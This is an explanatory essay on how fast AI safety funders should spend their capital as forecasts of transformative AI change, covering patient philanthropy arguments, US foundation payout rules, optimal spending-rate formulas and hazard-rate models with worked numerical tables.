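# How fast AI safety funders should spend as expectations about AI arrival change

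## What is a spending rate, and why would the arrival date of AI affect it?

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing great harm. Philanthropic funders pay for much of this work, including technical research, policy work, and the training of new researchers. A funder with a large fortune cannot usefully spend it all at once, so it has to decide how much to spend each year and how much to leave invested for later. Its spending rate is the share of its capital that it spends on its purpose in a year, and a spending schedule is a plan that sets this rate for each future year. All foundations face this choice, but it is harder for AI safety funders. Many of them expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, to arrive fairly soon, and their money may do much less good after that date, or much more.

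The largest of these funders is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A recruiting post by its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, names the foundation Good Ventures as Coefficient Giving's primary funding partner and mentions dozens of other AI safety funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's backers. Smaller grantmakers include Manifund, which the *AI safety funder bulletin* describes as an open platform where individual "regrantors" make their own decisions. There are also private donors with their own savings.

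### One billion dollars at three spending rates

Suppose a fund starts with $1 billion and each year earns a return, written r, of 7% after inflation on the capital it holds at the start of the year. It also spends a fixed percentage of that capital, called its spending rate. Each year its capital changes by the return minus the spending rate. It grows by 5% if the fund spends 2%, stays level if it spends 7%, and shrinks by 18% if it spends 25%.

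| Spending rate | Spending in year 1 | Total spent in ten years | Capital after ten years | Spending in year 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $20 million | $252 million | $1,629 million | $33 million |
| 7% | $70 million | $700 million | $1,000 million | $70 million |
| 25% | $250 million | $1,198 million | $137 million | $34 million |

The 25% fund gives away nearly five times as much over the decade as the 2% fund, and more than it started with. But its yearly spending falls below that of the 7% fund by the eighth year and below that of the 2% fund by the twelfth.

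Spending 7% here means spending what the money earns, so the capital stays the same. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, call this the "default" strategy and use it as a benchmark for their mathematical model. The strategy is convenient, but it bases the rate on stock market returns rather than on what the money could achieve in a given year.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to spend

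The simplest reason to wait is that invested money grows. A dollar invested at 7% a year becomes $1.97 after ten years, so if a dollar buys as much good then as it does now, a donor who waits can do almost twice as much. By then, the donor may also know which kinds of work were effective. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher William MacAskill compares the donor to an altruistic 18-year-old, who may do more good by going to university first than by starting work immediately. Patient philanthropy means investing money meant for good causes in order to give more later, often much later.

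While a fund waits to spend, it can lose its money, a catastrophe can make its purpose moot, or new trustees can care about different things. *Perpetuity or Bust*, Mintz and Hagle's guide for foundation boards, lists the risk of straying from the donor's wishes among the arguments for spending sooner. Funders can account for such risks with a discount rate, δ, which is the yearly rate at which they count later results for less, for reasons other than the arrival of AI. Cook and Corlouer use 2% as their standard value and also try 0.5% and 5%. At 2%, a ten-year delay reduces the value of a result by about 18%, so the $1.97 counts for about $1.61.

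Waiting still comes out ahead in that calculation, but only on the assumption that a dollar will buy as much in ten years as it does today. If the good a dollar can do falls by about 5% a year, the advantage disappears.

There are fair reasons to expect such a fall in AI safety. Some opportunities close. Cook and Corlouer, for example, allow for influence over AI development becoming more expensive as other parties compete for it. Later work also builds on earlier work. When Coefficient Giving began funding the field in 2015, the field was so small that the money went mainly to talent pipelines and early-stage research centres. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes the compounding benefits of early work as "especially pronounced" in AI safety and security. Coefficient Giving is judging its own record, so the claim deserves some caution, but it is easy to see how early work compounds, since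 someone who trained in 2016 can be leading a team and training others by 2026.

Money also cannot remove some delays. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written in 2026 by the head of that grantmaking, argues that organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money received today is worth more than money arriving in two years.

Learning can be a reason to spend now as well as a reason to wait. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* argues that funders learn by giving, because they can look back at their grants, see what worked and adjust. It also questions whether a donor used to giving small amounts can quickly move to giving huge ones. A funder that makes no grants for ten years will still learn from what others discover, but it will learn very little about its own judgment.

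If these were the only considerations, the best choice would often be to spend everything at once or nothing at all. Diminishing returns make it sensible to spend some of the money now and save the rest. Within any one year, each extra dollar tends to do less good than the one before, because the funder takes the best proposals first and capable people are hard to find quickly.

Suppose the good done in a year is the square root of the money spent, in millions of dollars. Then $100 million does 10 units of good, and $400 million does only 20. A funder with $400 million would do 20 units of good by spending it all in one year, but 40 by spending $100 million a year for four years, even if the unspent money earned no return.

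The square root is only one possible curve. Economists use a number called the curvature, θ, to describe how sharply the value of extra spending falls. The good done by spending x in a year is proportional to x^(1−θ), so the square root is the case θ = ½. When θ = 0, the value of extra spending doesn't fall, and when θ = 1, the good done follows the logarithm of x. The higher the curvature, the more a funder gains by spreading its money over the years.

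### Perpetual foundations, spend-downs and the 5% rule

Mintz and Hagle cite an estimate that 70% of foundations are perpetual, meaning that they plan to last forever. These foundations generally try to preserve the purchasing power of their assets so that later generations benefit as much as this one. A spend-down foundation plans to spend all its capital by a chosen date and then close. In the Gates Foundation's *Our story*, Bill Gates says the foundation will close on 31 December 2045 and promises to donate virtually all of his remaining wealth, about $200 billion, over the two decades before then.

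Mintz and Hagle note that the Gates Foundation previously planned to close twenty years after the deaths of Bill and Melinda Gates. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Strategic Time Horizons* (2024) uses the term "conditional end date" for plans like this, which depend on an event whose date nobody knows. The arrival date of transformative AI is also unknown. A founder's death does not make the foundation's money useless, but a funder may fear that AI's arrival will. That funder has to finish spending before AI arrives, without knowing when that will be.

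US law requires private foundations to spend a minimum percentage of their assets each year. Congress set this rate at 6% in 1969 and lowered it to 5% in 1976. Mintz and Hagle describe it as partly a political compromise and partly an attempt to let a foundation hold some low-risk investments, make its payments and still preserve the real value of its assets. The IRS, the US tax authority, explains in *Minimum investment return* that the 5% applies to the market value of a foundation's assets, excluding those it uses for charitable work and subtracting any debt it took on to buy the rest.

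A foundation with $1 billion in investments therefore has to pay out about $50 million for each year. It has until the end of the following year to do so, according to an IRS guide to the timing rules. The penalties for paying out too little, listed in the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, are 30% of the shortfall for each year or part of a year that it lasts, and a further 100% if the foundation does not make it up within 90 days of a notice. If the 2% fund in the table were a private foundation, it would fall $30 million short for its first year and owe $9 million in tax. A foundation can pay out more than the minimum without penalty and count the excess towards its minimum in the next five years.

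In practice, foundations treat the floor as a target. Sato (2026), in *Foundation giving is up—but what about the payout rate?*, reports a survey by Candid, an organisation that collects data on US foundations. The median payout rate, the share of assets that a foundation distributes under the tax rules, has been 5% for five years in a row. Only 8% of the foundations that Candid approached replied, but chance is unlikely to explain a median that stayed the same for five years.

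Sato's figures also illustrate the difference between giving more money and raising the spending rate. About two-thirds of the foundations gave more in 2025 than in 2024, but among those that reported a payout rate, 62% had kept it about the same and only 27% had raised it. Grants can grow because assets grow. If a fund goes from $1 billion to $2 billion and raises its grants from $50 million to $80 million, it gives 60% more, but its spending rate drops from 5% to 4%.

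There is evidence for a 5% payout rate, at least for a foundation with no end date. Mintz and Hagle describe a DeMarche Associates study that modelled hypothetical foundations from 1950 to 1998 at payout rates of 5%, 6% and 7%. The 5% foundation's annual spending overtook the 7% foundation's after 18 years and the 6% foundation's after 19. But that is too late for a funder that expects its money to matter for only ten years.

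### Commitments and disbursements

The amount a funder says it "gave" in a year can mean the grants it approved (commitments), which often cover several years, or the money it paid out (disbursements). Coefficient Giving's 2026 post mentions a $68 million renewal over three years for Epoch AI, a group that tracks the progress of AI. A tally of commitments can count the whole $68 million in the year of approval. If Coefficient Giving paid it in equal parts, disbursements would be about $23 million a year.

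The US payout rule counts money when a foundation pays it, with an exception for sums the foundation formally sets aside, according to the IRS's *Qualifying distributions*. A strict spending rate is also based on disbursements, but the yearly totals in Coefficient Giving's post are commitments. A funder that moves from one-year to three-year grants can thus report a large increase in giving well before its grantees receive most of the money.

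### What an AI timeline is, and what happens at the end of it

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the arrival date of transformative AI or AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work). People often quote only the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not, and that date can change. For example, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months since the group published its model. He was forecasting a narrow milestone, the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

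A funder needs the whole distribution of possible arrival dates, because its spread matters as well as its middle. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, shows this with an example from his own giving. He ignores investment returns and assumes that his money stops mattering after "the singularity". He would like to give equal amounts each year until then, since early gifts can compound and late ones are better informed. He would give 20% of his starting sum each year if the date were five years off, and 10% if it were ten. Treating the two dates as equally likely, he would put half his money into each plan. That comes to 15% of the starting sum each year for five years, then 5% a year for another five if the singularity hasn't happened by then.

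For the $1 billion fund this means $150 million a year and then $50 million. Dickens's percentages are shares of the starting sum, so the spending rate follows a different path: it begins at 15%, climbs to 37.5% in the fifth year as the capital shrinks, drops to 20% in the sixth and ends at 100% in the tenth. Hedging has a price, too. If AI arrives after five years, a quarter of the money is still in the bank. (Economists usually handle this kind of uncertainty with a hazard rate, the yearly chance that AI arrives given that it has not arrived yet.)

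All of this treats AI's arrival as a deadline. It assumes that safety money buys preparation, which comes too late once the systems exist and events have taken their course. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance that AGI goes well similarly depends on the research and influence that funders have built up by the time it arrives.

MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson dispute the deadline in a Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*. They think AGI changes what money can buy, because once AI systems can truly replace human workers, funders no longer have to wait for organisations to hire. They argue for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, rather than before it.

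Suppose AI arrives just as the ten years in the table end. If arrival is a deadline, money left unspent can no longer do much. The 2% fund has spent $252 million and has $1.6 billion left, while the 25% fund has spent $1.2 billion and has $137 million left. If a dollar instead buys far more after arrival, the 2% fund has nearly twelve times as much to spend then as the 25% fund. So when AI is expected sooner than before, a funder that sees arrival as a deadline has fewer years to use its money and should spend faster, while a funder that expects its money to go further afterwards has a shorter wait and may have no reason to spend faster.

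## When does it pay a donor to invest and give later?

People argued about saving money for later good causes well before they argued about AI. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted in the forum post *A Rational Altruist Punch in The Stomach*, calculated that a 2% yearly return multiplies a sum by 10^100 over 12,000 years, even after allowing for a 99.9% chance that nobody is there to receive it. No such fortune could exist, since the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, but Hanson was using the example to question people's sincerity. He argued that people who say they care about the distant future could help it very cheaply by investing, and hardly anyone does.

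Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, developed this into a detailed case for patient philanthropy. He explained it to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in Wiblin, Lempel and Harris's *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020). At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes more than $125,000 in a century and about $17 million in two. Later donors also know more. A donor two hundred years ago had no germ theory, so could not have known that malaria nets were a good buy. It would also be a coincidence if the present were the time when money can do the most.

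Investment growth alone doesn't justify waiting, because the cost of doing good may rise just as fast. Trammell's case for waiting relies on other people's impatience. Most people have some "pure time preference", meaning that they value their own welfare less merely because it comes later. *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* gives an example in which investors discount future welfare at 2% a year and are just willing to save at a 7% return. The cost of a unit of welfare must then be rising by only 5% a year, because the other 2% compensates them for waiting. A donor who doesn't mind waiting gains that 2% every year, which compounds to about sevenfold over a century.

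Land prices illustrate how cheaply impatient people sell future benefits. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that a hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of buying land outright, so the permanent right to the land from year 100 costs about 10% of that price.

### The best constant spending rate

How much to save depends on the return r, the discount rate δ and the curvature θ. The expression s^(1−θ) gives the good done by spending s, with a minus sign in front when θ is above 1 so that more spending still does more good. For a funder that is the only one supporting a cause and wants to maximize the total discounted good it does, the best spending rate can be derived in four steps.

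1. In a year when the funder spends s, one extra dollar does good in proportion to s^(−θ).
2. If the funder holds that dollar for a year, the dollar grows by r, while the good it does counts for less by δ. On the best schedule, moving a dollar from one year to the next gains nothing. So s^(−θ) has to fall by r − δ a year, which means that spending has to grow by (r − δ)/θ a year.
3. A funder that spends a constant share of its capital sees its capital grow by r minus that share. Its spending grows at the same pace.
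4. The two growth rates must match, so r − rate = (r − δ)/θ.

Rearranging gives the formula:

rate = r − (r − δ)/θ

The percentages add up exactly like this when growth is continuous. With yearly compounding, the answers differ slightly. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, a 2020 essay by Dickens, credits the underlying result to the mathematician Frank Ramsey (1928) and this way of writing it to Trammell.

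With r = 7% and δ = 2%, a $1 billion fund gets these answers:

| Curvature θ | Best spending rate | Spending in year 1 | Yearly growth of spending | Spending in year 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5% | $45 million | 2.5% | $94 million |
| 1 | 2% | $20 million | 5% | $86 million |
| 0.8 | 0.75% | $7.5 million | 6.25% | $46 million |

All three rates are below the 5% that US law requires private foundations to spend. When θ = 1, the investment return drops out of the formula, so the best rate is the discount rate. As θ rises, the best rate climbs towards 7%, at which the fund spends exactly what it earns.

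At θ = 0.7 the formula gives −0.14%, and a funder can't spend a negative amount. The result is negative because spending would have to grow by 7.14% a year while the money grows by only 7%. If a funder postpones any whole schedule by a year, every payment is 7% larger. With θ = 0.7, a payment 7% larger does about 2.1% more good (7% × 0.3), but the delay reduces the good done by 2%, so the postponed schedule is about 0.1% better. Postponing it again improves it again, so there is no best plan, and a funder that always takes the better option never spends anything.

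The turning point is θ = 5/7, or about 0.71. At θ = 0.8, postponing by a year adds 1.4% and loses 2%, so a best plan exists. The square-root curve has θ = ½, well below the turning point, and with these numbers each year of delay gains about 1.5%. Nobody has measured θ to within a tenth for AI safety or most other causes, so a funder should be wary of any recommendation that depends on whether θ is above or below 0.71.

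The discount rate is also uncertain. In a 2020 essay, Dickens estimated its components: 0.5% a year for an institution failing or abandoning its values, at most 0.2% for extinction, at most 3% for AI making money useless, and between −10% and +10% for changes in giving opportunities. The last range is much wider than the other three combined. Dickens thought that donors to neglected causes were learning so quickly that their overall discount rate was negative, which meant they should postpone most spending until the learning slowed. He also called his figures unreliable and noted that funding research is itself a form of spending, so even donors who postpone most of their spending would still have research to fund.

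### When two funders differ in patience

Most funders share their cause with others. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied funders who pay for the same thing but discount the future at different rates. Economists had usually assumed that all funders use the same rate, and he found that even small differences change the outcome a lot.

His model has one public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. Each funder has a fixed sum to spend on it and a constant discount rate. Funders care about total spending each year, not who does it. Each extra dollar adds less value as spending rises, with constant curvature, and the model has no end date.

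For example, two funds might each hold $500 million and earn 7%, with θ = 1. The patient fund has a discount rate of 2% and the impatient one 6%. Each fixes its spending schedule at the start, knowing the other's. If each ignored the other, the patient fund would start by spending $10 million a year and the impatient one $30 million.

The patient fund wants total spending to grow by 5% a year (r − δ), while the impatient fund wants growth of only 1%. By the patient fund's standards, the early years already get too much money compared with the later ones. Its next dollar would do more good later than now, so it spends nothing and invests.

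The impatient fund has less reason to save because another fund will pay for the later years. It starts by spending $40 million a year instead of $30 million and runs out of money after about 23 years. By then the patient fund has about $2.5 billion and takes over, spending 2% of that, or $50 million, in the first year.

The impatient fund benefits more from this, because it spends all of its own money in the years it cares about most and the patient fund pays for the rest. It benefits even more if it can commit to a schedule before the patient fund chooses. In that case, its spending starts at about $50 million and ends within 16 years, and the patient fund has to step in with only $1.5 billion. Trammell calls this a first-mover advantage.

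Waiting is nevertheless the patient fund's best reply, and the fund gains more from waiting the smaller its share of the money. In the example where both funds fix their schedules at the start, the patient fund takes over once 2% of its capital equals what the impatient fund is spending. The wait is ln(1 + δᵢBᵢ/δₚBₚ)/δᵢ years, where B is a fund's starting capital and the subscripts i and p mark the impatient and patient funds.

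| Patient fund's share of the money at the start | Years before it spends anything | Good done by a dollar held until then, compared with a dollar spent at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23 | 2.5 times |
| 10% | 56 | 9 times |
| 1% | 95 | 45 times |

Each year of waiting makes the patient fund's dollar more valuable by 4%, the gap between the two discount rates, and a small fund can wait longer before it is big enough to drive down the value of its own spending. This is why Trammell finds that the gain from acting patiently typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share shrinks towards zero. The gain is measured by the patient funder's own values, so someone who thinks later results matter less has no reason to be persuaded by it.

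In the earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, Trammell (2020) also let the patient funder pay the others to spend more slowly. That funder often does best to invest everything until it can afford subsidies large enough to bring about the spending schedule it wants. Trammell concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

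In an EA Forum discussion of the interview, Trammell guessed that a perfectly patient funder who shares a narrow cause with one equally rich, ordinarily impatient funder should wait about fifty years before spending. He guessed the wait would be about a thousand years if the goal were to raise human consumption in general. He admitted that such a fund would probably never survive that long, though the policy would still maximise expected welfare. Neither wait would help a funder who expects transformative AI within ten years and thinks its money will be worthless afterwards.

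Some laboratory evidence suggests that people divide up time in this way. In *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences*, Agranov, Kim and Yariv had players with different discount rates play repeated coordination games. When the rates were far apart, the impatient players usually took the higher payoffs first and the patient players took them from then on. The players were trading private winnings, though, so the result may not apply to foundations.

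A legal minimum payout hurts the patient fund most. If the fund in the example had to pay out 5% a year, its capital would grow by 2% a year instead of 7%, and after 23 years it would have about $0.8 billion instead of $2.5 billion.

### Can a fund last, and keep its values?

If a fund has a 0.5% risk each year of failing or changing its values, as in Dickens's 2020 essay, it has a 61% chance of lasting a century but less than a 1% chance of lasting a thousand years. Government seizure looks like a small part of that risk, since only two of 23 major countries, Russia and China, seized assets nationwide between 1900 and 2018.

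Including such risks in the discount rate makes waiting less attractive but doesn't rule it out. When θ = 1, an extra 0.5% of risk raises the best spending rate by 0.5 percentage points. Several funds in different countries, with different trustees, are also unlikely to fail together.

Private donors are in a worse position to wait than institutions are. Dickens cites surveys suggesting that around 10% of people in the effective altruism movement drop out each year, which is more than the stock market earns. A donor who takes this figure seriously should move the money to an institution soon, even if the institution doesn't spend it right away.

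Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, raises a political objection that is harder to answer. Bouchard thinks governments would almost certainly outlaw patient foundations if they grew as rich as compound interest implies, and would be right to do so. Trammell replies that his argument can accommodate a significant risk of expropriation every year. That is a fair answer for a steady risk, but a ban provoked by the funds' own wealth would become more likely as they grew richer and would hit all of them at once, so neither a constant discount rate nor spreading money across funds deals with it.

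A fund can also follow its founder's wishes too closely. Wiblin and colleagues mention the Rhodes Scholarships, whose original charter limited them to white Christian men. Giving trustees more discretion guards against a founder's mistakes, but it also makes it easier for them to abandon what the founder got right. Jason, a commenter on Bouchard's post, adds that discretion lets trustees start spending if the next ten or twenty years look dangerous for the fund.

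### Could the recipients invest the money themselves?

Bouchard compares two ways to give $10 billion to the world's poorest people. The donor can give it to them now, so that they can put it in an index fund returning 7% a year, or invest it for them and hand over $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. The final sum is the same, but in the first case the poor own the money all along. If they would rather spend it on food or housing, that presumably does them more good. On this view, investing first only appears to increase the donor's impact.

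A commenter called groundsloth replied that people alive in a hundred years cannot receive anything today, and that their great-grandparents would spend some of the money before it reached them. This is also Trammell's central point. He thinks recipients would save too little, because people discount their own future and care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who values all generations equally should be more patient than today's recipients would like.

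Bouchard rightly calls this paternalistic. Whether that is a decisive fault depends on whether a donor should serve the wishes of living people or weigh the interests of people who have no say yet. The returns are also disputed. Another commenter, David T, cites cash-transfer trials in which a durable metal roof earned at least 19% a year, far more than shares. Groundsloth doubts that families pass on such gains in full to the next generation.

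The objection is weak where no recipient could hold the money. Jason gives the example of a donor who wants to rescue dogs from shelters. AI safety is mostly similar, because a funder buys research and policy work for everyone's benefit and there is nobody it could just give the cash to.

### Do the best opportunities come first?

*A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a 2025 forum post, considers this question for cash given to the global poor. If welfare follows the logarithm of income, the good an extra dollar does is inversely proportional to the recipient's income. Incomes at the top of the poorest tenth of the world's population have grown by 2.62% a year over 35 years, while shares have returned about 5.2% a year over 125 years. At those rates, the good done by an invested gift grows by roughly 2.5% a year, and waiting does more good as long as shares return more than the incomes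 of the poor grow.

The gain from waiting is smaller than it looks. In the comments, the post's author notes that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, sometimes uses a curvature of 1.59 instead of 1. The value of a dollar to the recipient then falls by about 4.2% a year, leaving a gain of only 1%. The gift also grows faster than incomes, so it eventually becomes so large that its last dollars do less good. There is therefore a best date to give, after which further waiting reduces the benefit.

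Bouchard gets the opposite answer with health charities. At GiveWell's estimate of $3,000 to $5,500 per life, $10 billion saves at least 1,818,000 lives now. If the poorest countries are as rich in a century as the United States is today, saving a life may cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion that the investment grows to would save only 1,157,000. The result depends on that future cost. Waiting saves more lives if the cost is below about $4.8 million, and reaching $7.5 million would require it to rise by about 7.5% a year for a hundred years. Groundsloth adds that only one large region has to stay poor for waiting to save more lives.

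The short record does not show good giving opportunities running out. Dickens's 2020 essay lists GiveWell's estimates for its most cost-effective charity, which fell from $2,066 per life saved or equivalent benefit in 2012 to $443 in 2019, adjusted for inflation. He warns against taking the estimates literally, and eight years of data are weak evidence about trends over a century.

Trammell's own example is a donor trying to start economic growth in a country that would otherwise stagnate for 200 years. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of success. If the donor invests it for a century first, it grows to $868 million, which he supposes has a 4% chance. Success doubles the country's yearly welfare from one unit to two. Spending now is then worth 1% of 200 years of extra welfare, or 2 units, and waiting is worth 4% of the remaining 100 years, or 4 units. But if the country would have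 started growing by itself after 130 years, spending now is worth more, at 1.3 units against 1.2. Trammell says he wants to delay only some of today's spending on global poverty and health, and that a hundred years may be the wrong wait for a given cause.

Bouchard also accuses patient donors of free-riding by letting others do the early work and then taking credit for cheap results. A donor who saved in 1900 to campaign for gay rights once the public was ready would have depended on the people who changed public opinion. Jason replies that lack of money was probably not what held the cause back in 1900, and that some changes have to wait for an older generation to lose power. For AI safety, the empirical question is whether more money today would produce more trained researchers and working organisations, or whether something else is holding them back.

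The rest of the argument is hard to apply to that kind of work. Market returns are linked to the cost of helping people through cash transfers, because both depend on how people value their own consumption over time, but they have no such link to the cost of reducing the risk of a catastrophe. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* acknowledges that nobody has a simple model of how the cost of cutting such risks changes over time. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* goes further and says the patient argument does not apply straightforwardly to improving the long-term future. Its author leaned towards spending more at the time, though without much confidence.

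### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund in October 2021 to invest money and give it later. It started with $1 million from its first supporters, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell sits on the Fund's management committee. The Fund invests in a global index of shares while it waits for exceptional opportunities, which it expects may be years, decades or centuries away. In the meantime it gives away less than 1% of its money a year, to stay practised at making grants.

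The Fund is still tiny. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page put its investments at $3,249,320 in November 2026. The Fund granted $2,000 in 2023, $2,600 in 2024 and $5,393 in 2025. The 2025 grant went to METR, a group that measures how fast AI systems are improving. It equals about 0.17% of the Fund's November 2026 investments, well below even the 0.75% in the table of best rates.

Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income, no longer recommends the Patient Philanthropy Fund, though people can still donate to it through the site. The organisation now recommends only programmes that a few evaluators it has vetted recommend, so the change was not a judgement about whether donors should invest and give later.

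Founders Pledge plans to make the Fund an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then. At a 7% return and with no new gifts, it would have about $4.6 million in late 2031. To reach $10 million in time, it would need to grow by about 25% a year, with most of that growth coming from new donors.

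## How does a chance that AI arrives soon change the best spending rate?

A funder that waits decades to spend its money is betting that the money will still be useful then. A funder that expects transformative AI soon has to estimate the risk that it won't be. The usual measure is the hazard rate, h, which is the chance that transformative AI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already.

The simplest timeline has a hazard rate that never changes. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived after t years is then e^(−ht). At the median date this chance is one half, which gives the conversion:

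h = ln 2 / median

Here ln 2 is about 0.693, and the median is measured in years from now. A median of ten years means a hazard rate of 6.9% a year. The average wait is longer, at 14.4 years, because a constant hazard leaves a 25% chance that AI takes more than twenty years to arrive.

Suppose first that a fund does its good year by year, and that its money becomes useless the moment AI arrives. Each year of delay then carries a chance h that the money never does anything. That is just like the other risks in the discount rate, so h adds to δ in the constant-rate formula:

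rate = r − (r − δ − h)/θ

With θ = 1, the best rate is δ + h. A fund with a 2% discount rate would raise its spending from 2% to 8.9% a year if its managers came to believe that the median time until AI arrives is ten years. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, credit this rule to the economist Yaari's analysis of a consumer who doesn't know how long he will live and doesn't want to leave anything to heirs.

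### When the payoff comes at arrival

The benefit of safety research comes when AI arrives, whenever that is, rather than year by year. Cook and Corlouer build their model around this. Their best guess is that research grows with spending to the power of 0.3, so doubling a year's budget adds 23% to that year's research. Their full model has to be solved by computer, partly because it uses an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, but a simplified version can be solved with a few lines of algebra.

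Suppose spending x in a year adds x^0.3 to a stock of useful work, the chance that AI goes well rises in proportion to the stock when AI arrives, and any money left over then is worthless. Work done in year t counts if AI arrives after year t, which has probability e^(−ht). With no other discounting, the expected amount of useful work is the sum over all years of e^(−ht) × x^0.3.

This has the same form as the year-by-year case, with h as the whole discount rate and a curvature of 0.7. Putting those into the formula gives r − (r − h)/0.7, or:

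rate = (h − 0.3r)/0.7

The numerator is the net share of expected value lost by postponing the whole schedule by a year. Postponing loses a share h because AI may arrive first, but gains 2.1% because every payment is 7% larger. If h is below 2.1%, which means the median arrival date is more than 33 years away, postponing further always increases expected value, so there is no best plan.

For a $1 billion fund earning 7%:

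| Median arrival | Hazard rate | Best spending rate | Starting pace of spending | Capital at the median date, if AI has not arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.5% | 2.0% | $20 million a year | $2.7 billion |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 6.9% | $69 million a year | $1.0 billion |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 16.8% | $168 million a year | $0.6 billion |
| 3 years | 23.1% | 30.0% | $300 million a year | $0.5 billion |

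Even the fund with a three-year median for AI's arrival still has half its money after three years. AI is as likely to arrive after that point as before it, so the money has to cover the later years too.

An additional discount rate of 2% adds 2.9 percentage points to every row. But if research goes stale at a steady rate, nothing changes, because each year's work loses, on average, the same share of its value before AI arrives.

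### Why the response is so steep

Cutting the median from twenty years to five multiplies the best spending rate by more than eight. The hazard rate, h, is inversely proportional to the median, so it quadruples. The best rate grows by a larger factor because it depends on h minus the gain from delay, which stays fixed at 2.1%. At long medians h is close to 2.1%, so a small change in h changes the difference proportionally much more. Dividing that difference by 0.7 then turns each extra percentage point of hazard into about 1.4 points of spending.

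A one-year shift in a forecast therefore changes the best spending rate far more when the date is close. Moving the median from 20 years away to 19 raises the rate by about a quarter of a percentage point, while moving it from four years to three raises it by eight percentage points.

The exponent of 0.3 is a guess, and Cook and Corlouer's 90% range for it runs from 0.1 to 0.6. At a five-year median, those extremes give spending rates of 15% and 24%. At a twenty-year median, the low exponent gives 3% and the high one gives no best plan. But at a ten-year median, every exponent in the range gives about 7%.

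A funder should spend exactly what its capital earns when the hazard rate equals the return, which at a 7% return happens when the median is 9.9 years. The fund should shrink if the median is shorter than that and grow if it is longer. This is the most robust result in the simple model because it holds whatever exponent is used for diminishing returns. It does depend on the return, so the much higher returns that some investors expect from AI shares would shift the dividing line to a shorter median.

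### Why the rate stays the same while the years pass

Under a constant hazard, the chance that AI arrives in the next year stays the same for as long as it hasn't arrived. A forecaster who gives a median of 2036 in 2026 will give 2041 in 2031 if AI hasn't arrived by then. The funder faces the same problem each year with a different amount of money, so the best share of it to spend never changes. With a five-year median, the capital and the dollar amount spent both shrink by about 10% a year.

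If the median time until AI arrives is ten years, a funder that treated that date as certain would start by spending 8.6% of its capital a year, raise its spending by 10% a year and run out of money at the end of the ten years. There is a 50% chance that AI would not have arrived by then. In expectation, this plan produces about 39% less useful work than spending a steady 6.9% of capital a year.

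Using the average wait of 14.4 years as the deadline is also wrong, because it gives a starting rate of 5.5%, which is too low. A twelve-year deadline happens to give the right spending in the first year, but the wrong spending in every later year.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz proved a general version of this for a natural resource, such as oil, that will lose value when somebody invents a substitute. If the owners know the invention date and it is far enough away, they should use up the resource on that date. If they don't know the date, they should always keep some in reserve until the invention comes. So no known date leads to the same plan as an uncertain one. Dasgupta and Stiglitz also found that uncertainty can raise or lower early use, depending on the size of the stock.

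### When the yearly chance rises and then falls

Few people believe in a constant hazard, which means that AI has the same chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already. Many forecasters think arrival is more likely during a particular stretch of years. If current methods are going to produce transformative AI, they will probably do so fairly soon. If they don't, it may require something that takes much longer to find.

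Under the rule for this case, spending should grow by (r − h)/0.7 a year, where r is the return and h is the current hazard rate. Spending therefore rises in years when the hazard rate is below the return and falls in years when it is above.

Suppose a funder thinks the hazard rate is 5% for three years, 20% for the next five, and 4% after that. The median arrival time is then 5.7 years away, and there is a 68% chance that AI arrives within eight years. If the hazard rate were constant with the same median, the best spending rate would be 14%, but under this forecast it starts at 7.0%. It rises to 7.6% after three years, then falls to 2.7% by year eight and stays there.

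| Time | Yearly spending | Capital | Spending rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $70 million | $1,000 million | 7.0% |
| Year 3 | $76 million | $992 million | 7.6% |
| Year 8 | $30 million | $1,103 million | 2.7% |

Two timelines with the same median can thus justify spending that differs by a factor of two. The difference comes from the 32% chance that the dangerous years pass without AI. In that case the funder has a long time to invest, so it is worth saving money for it. Adding 2% discounting for other reasons makes those distant years count for less and raises the starting spending rate to 12%.

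The example also shows why a funder can't choose a spending rate by looking up this year's hazard in the first table. The best rate would be 4.1% if the hazard stayed at 5% forever and 26% if it stayed at 20%. The funder should spend more than 4.1% at the start because early work still counts if AI arrives in the dangerous years, and much less than 26% during those years because they will end.

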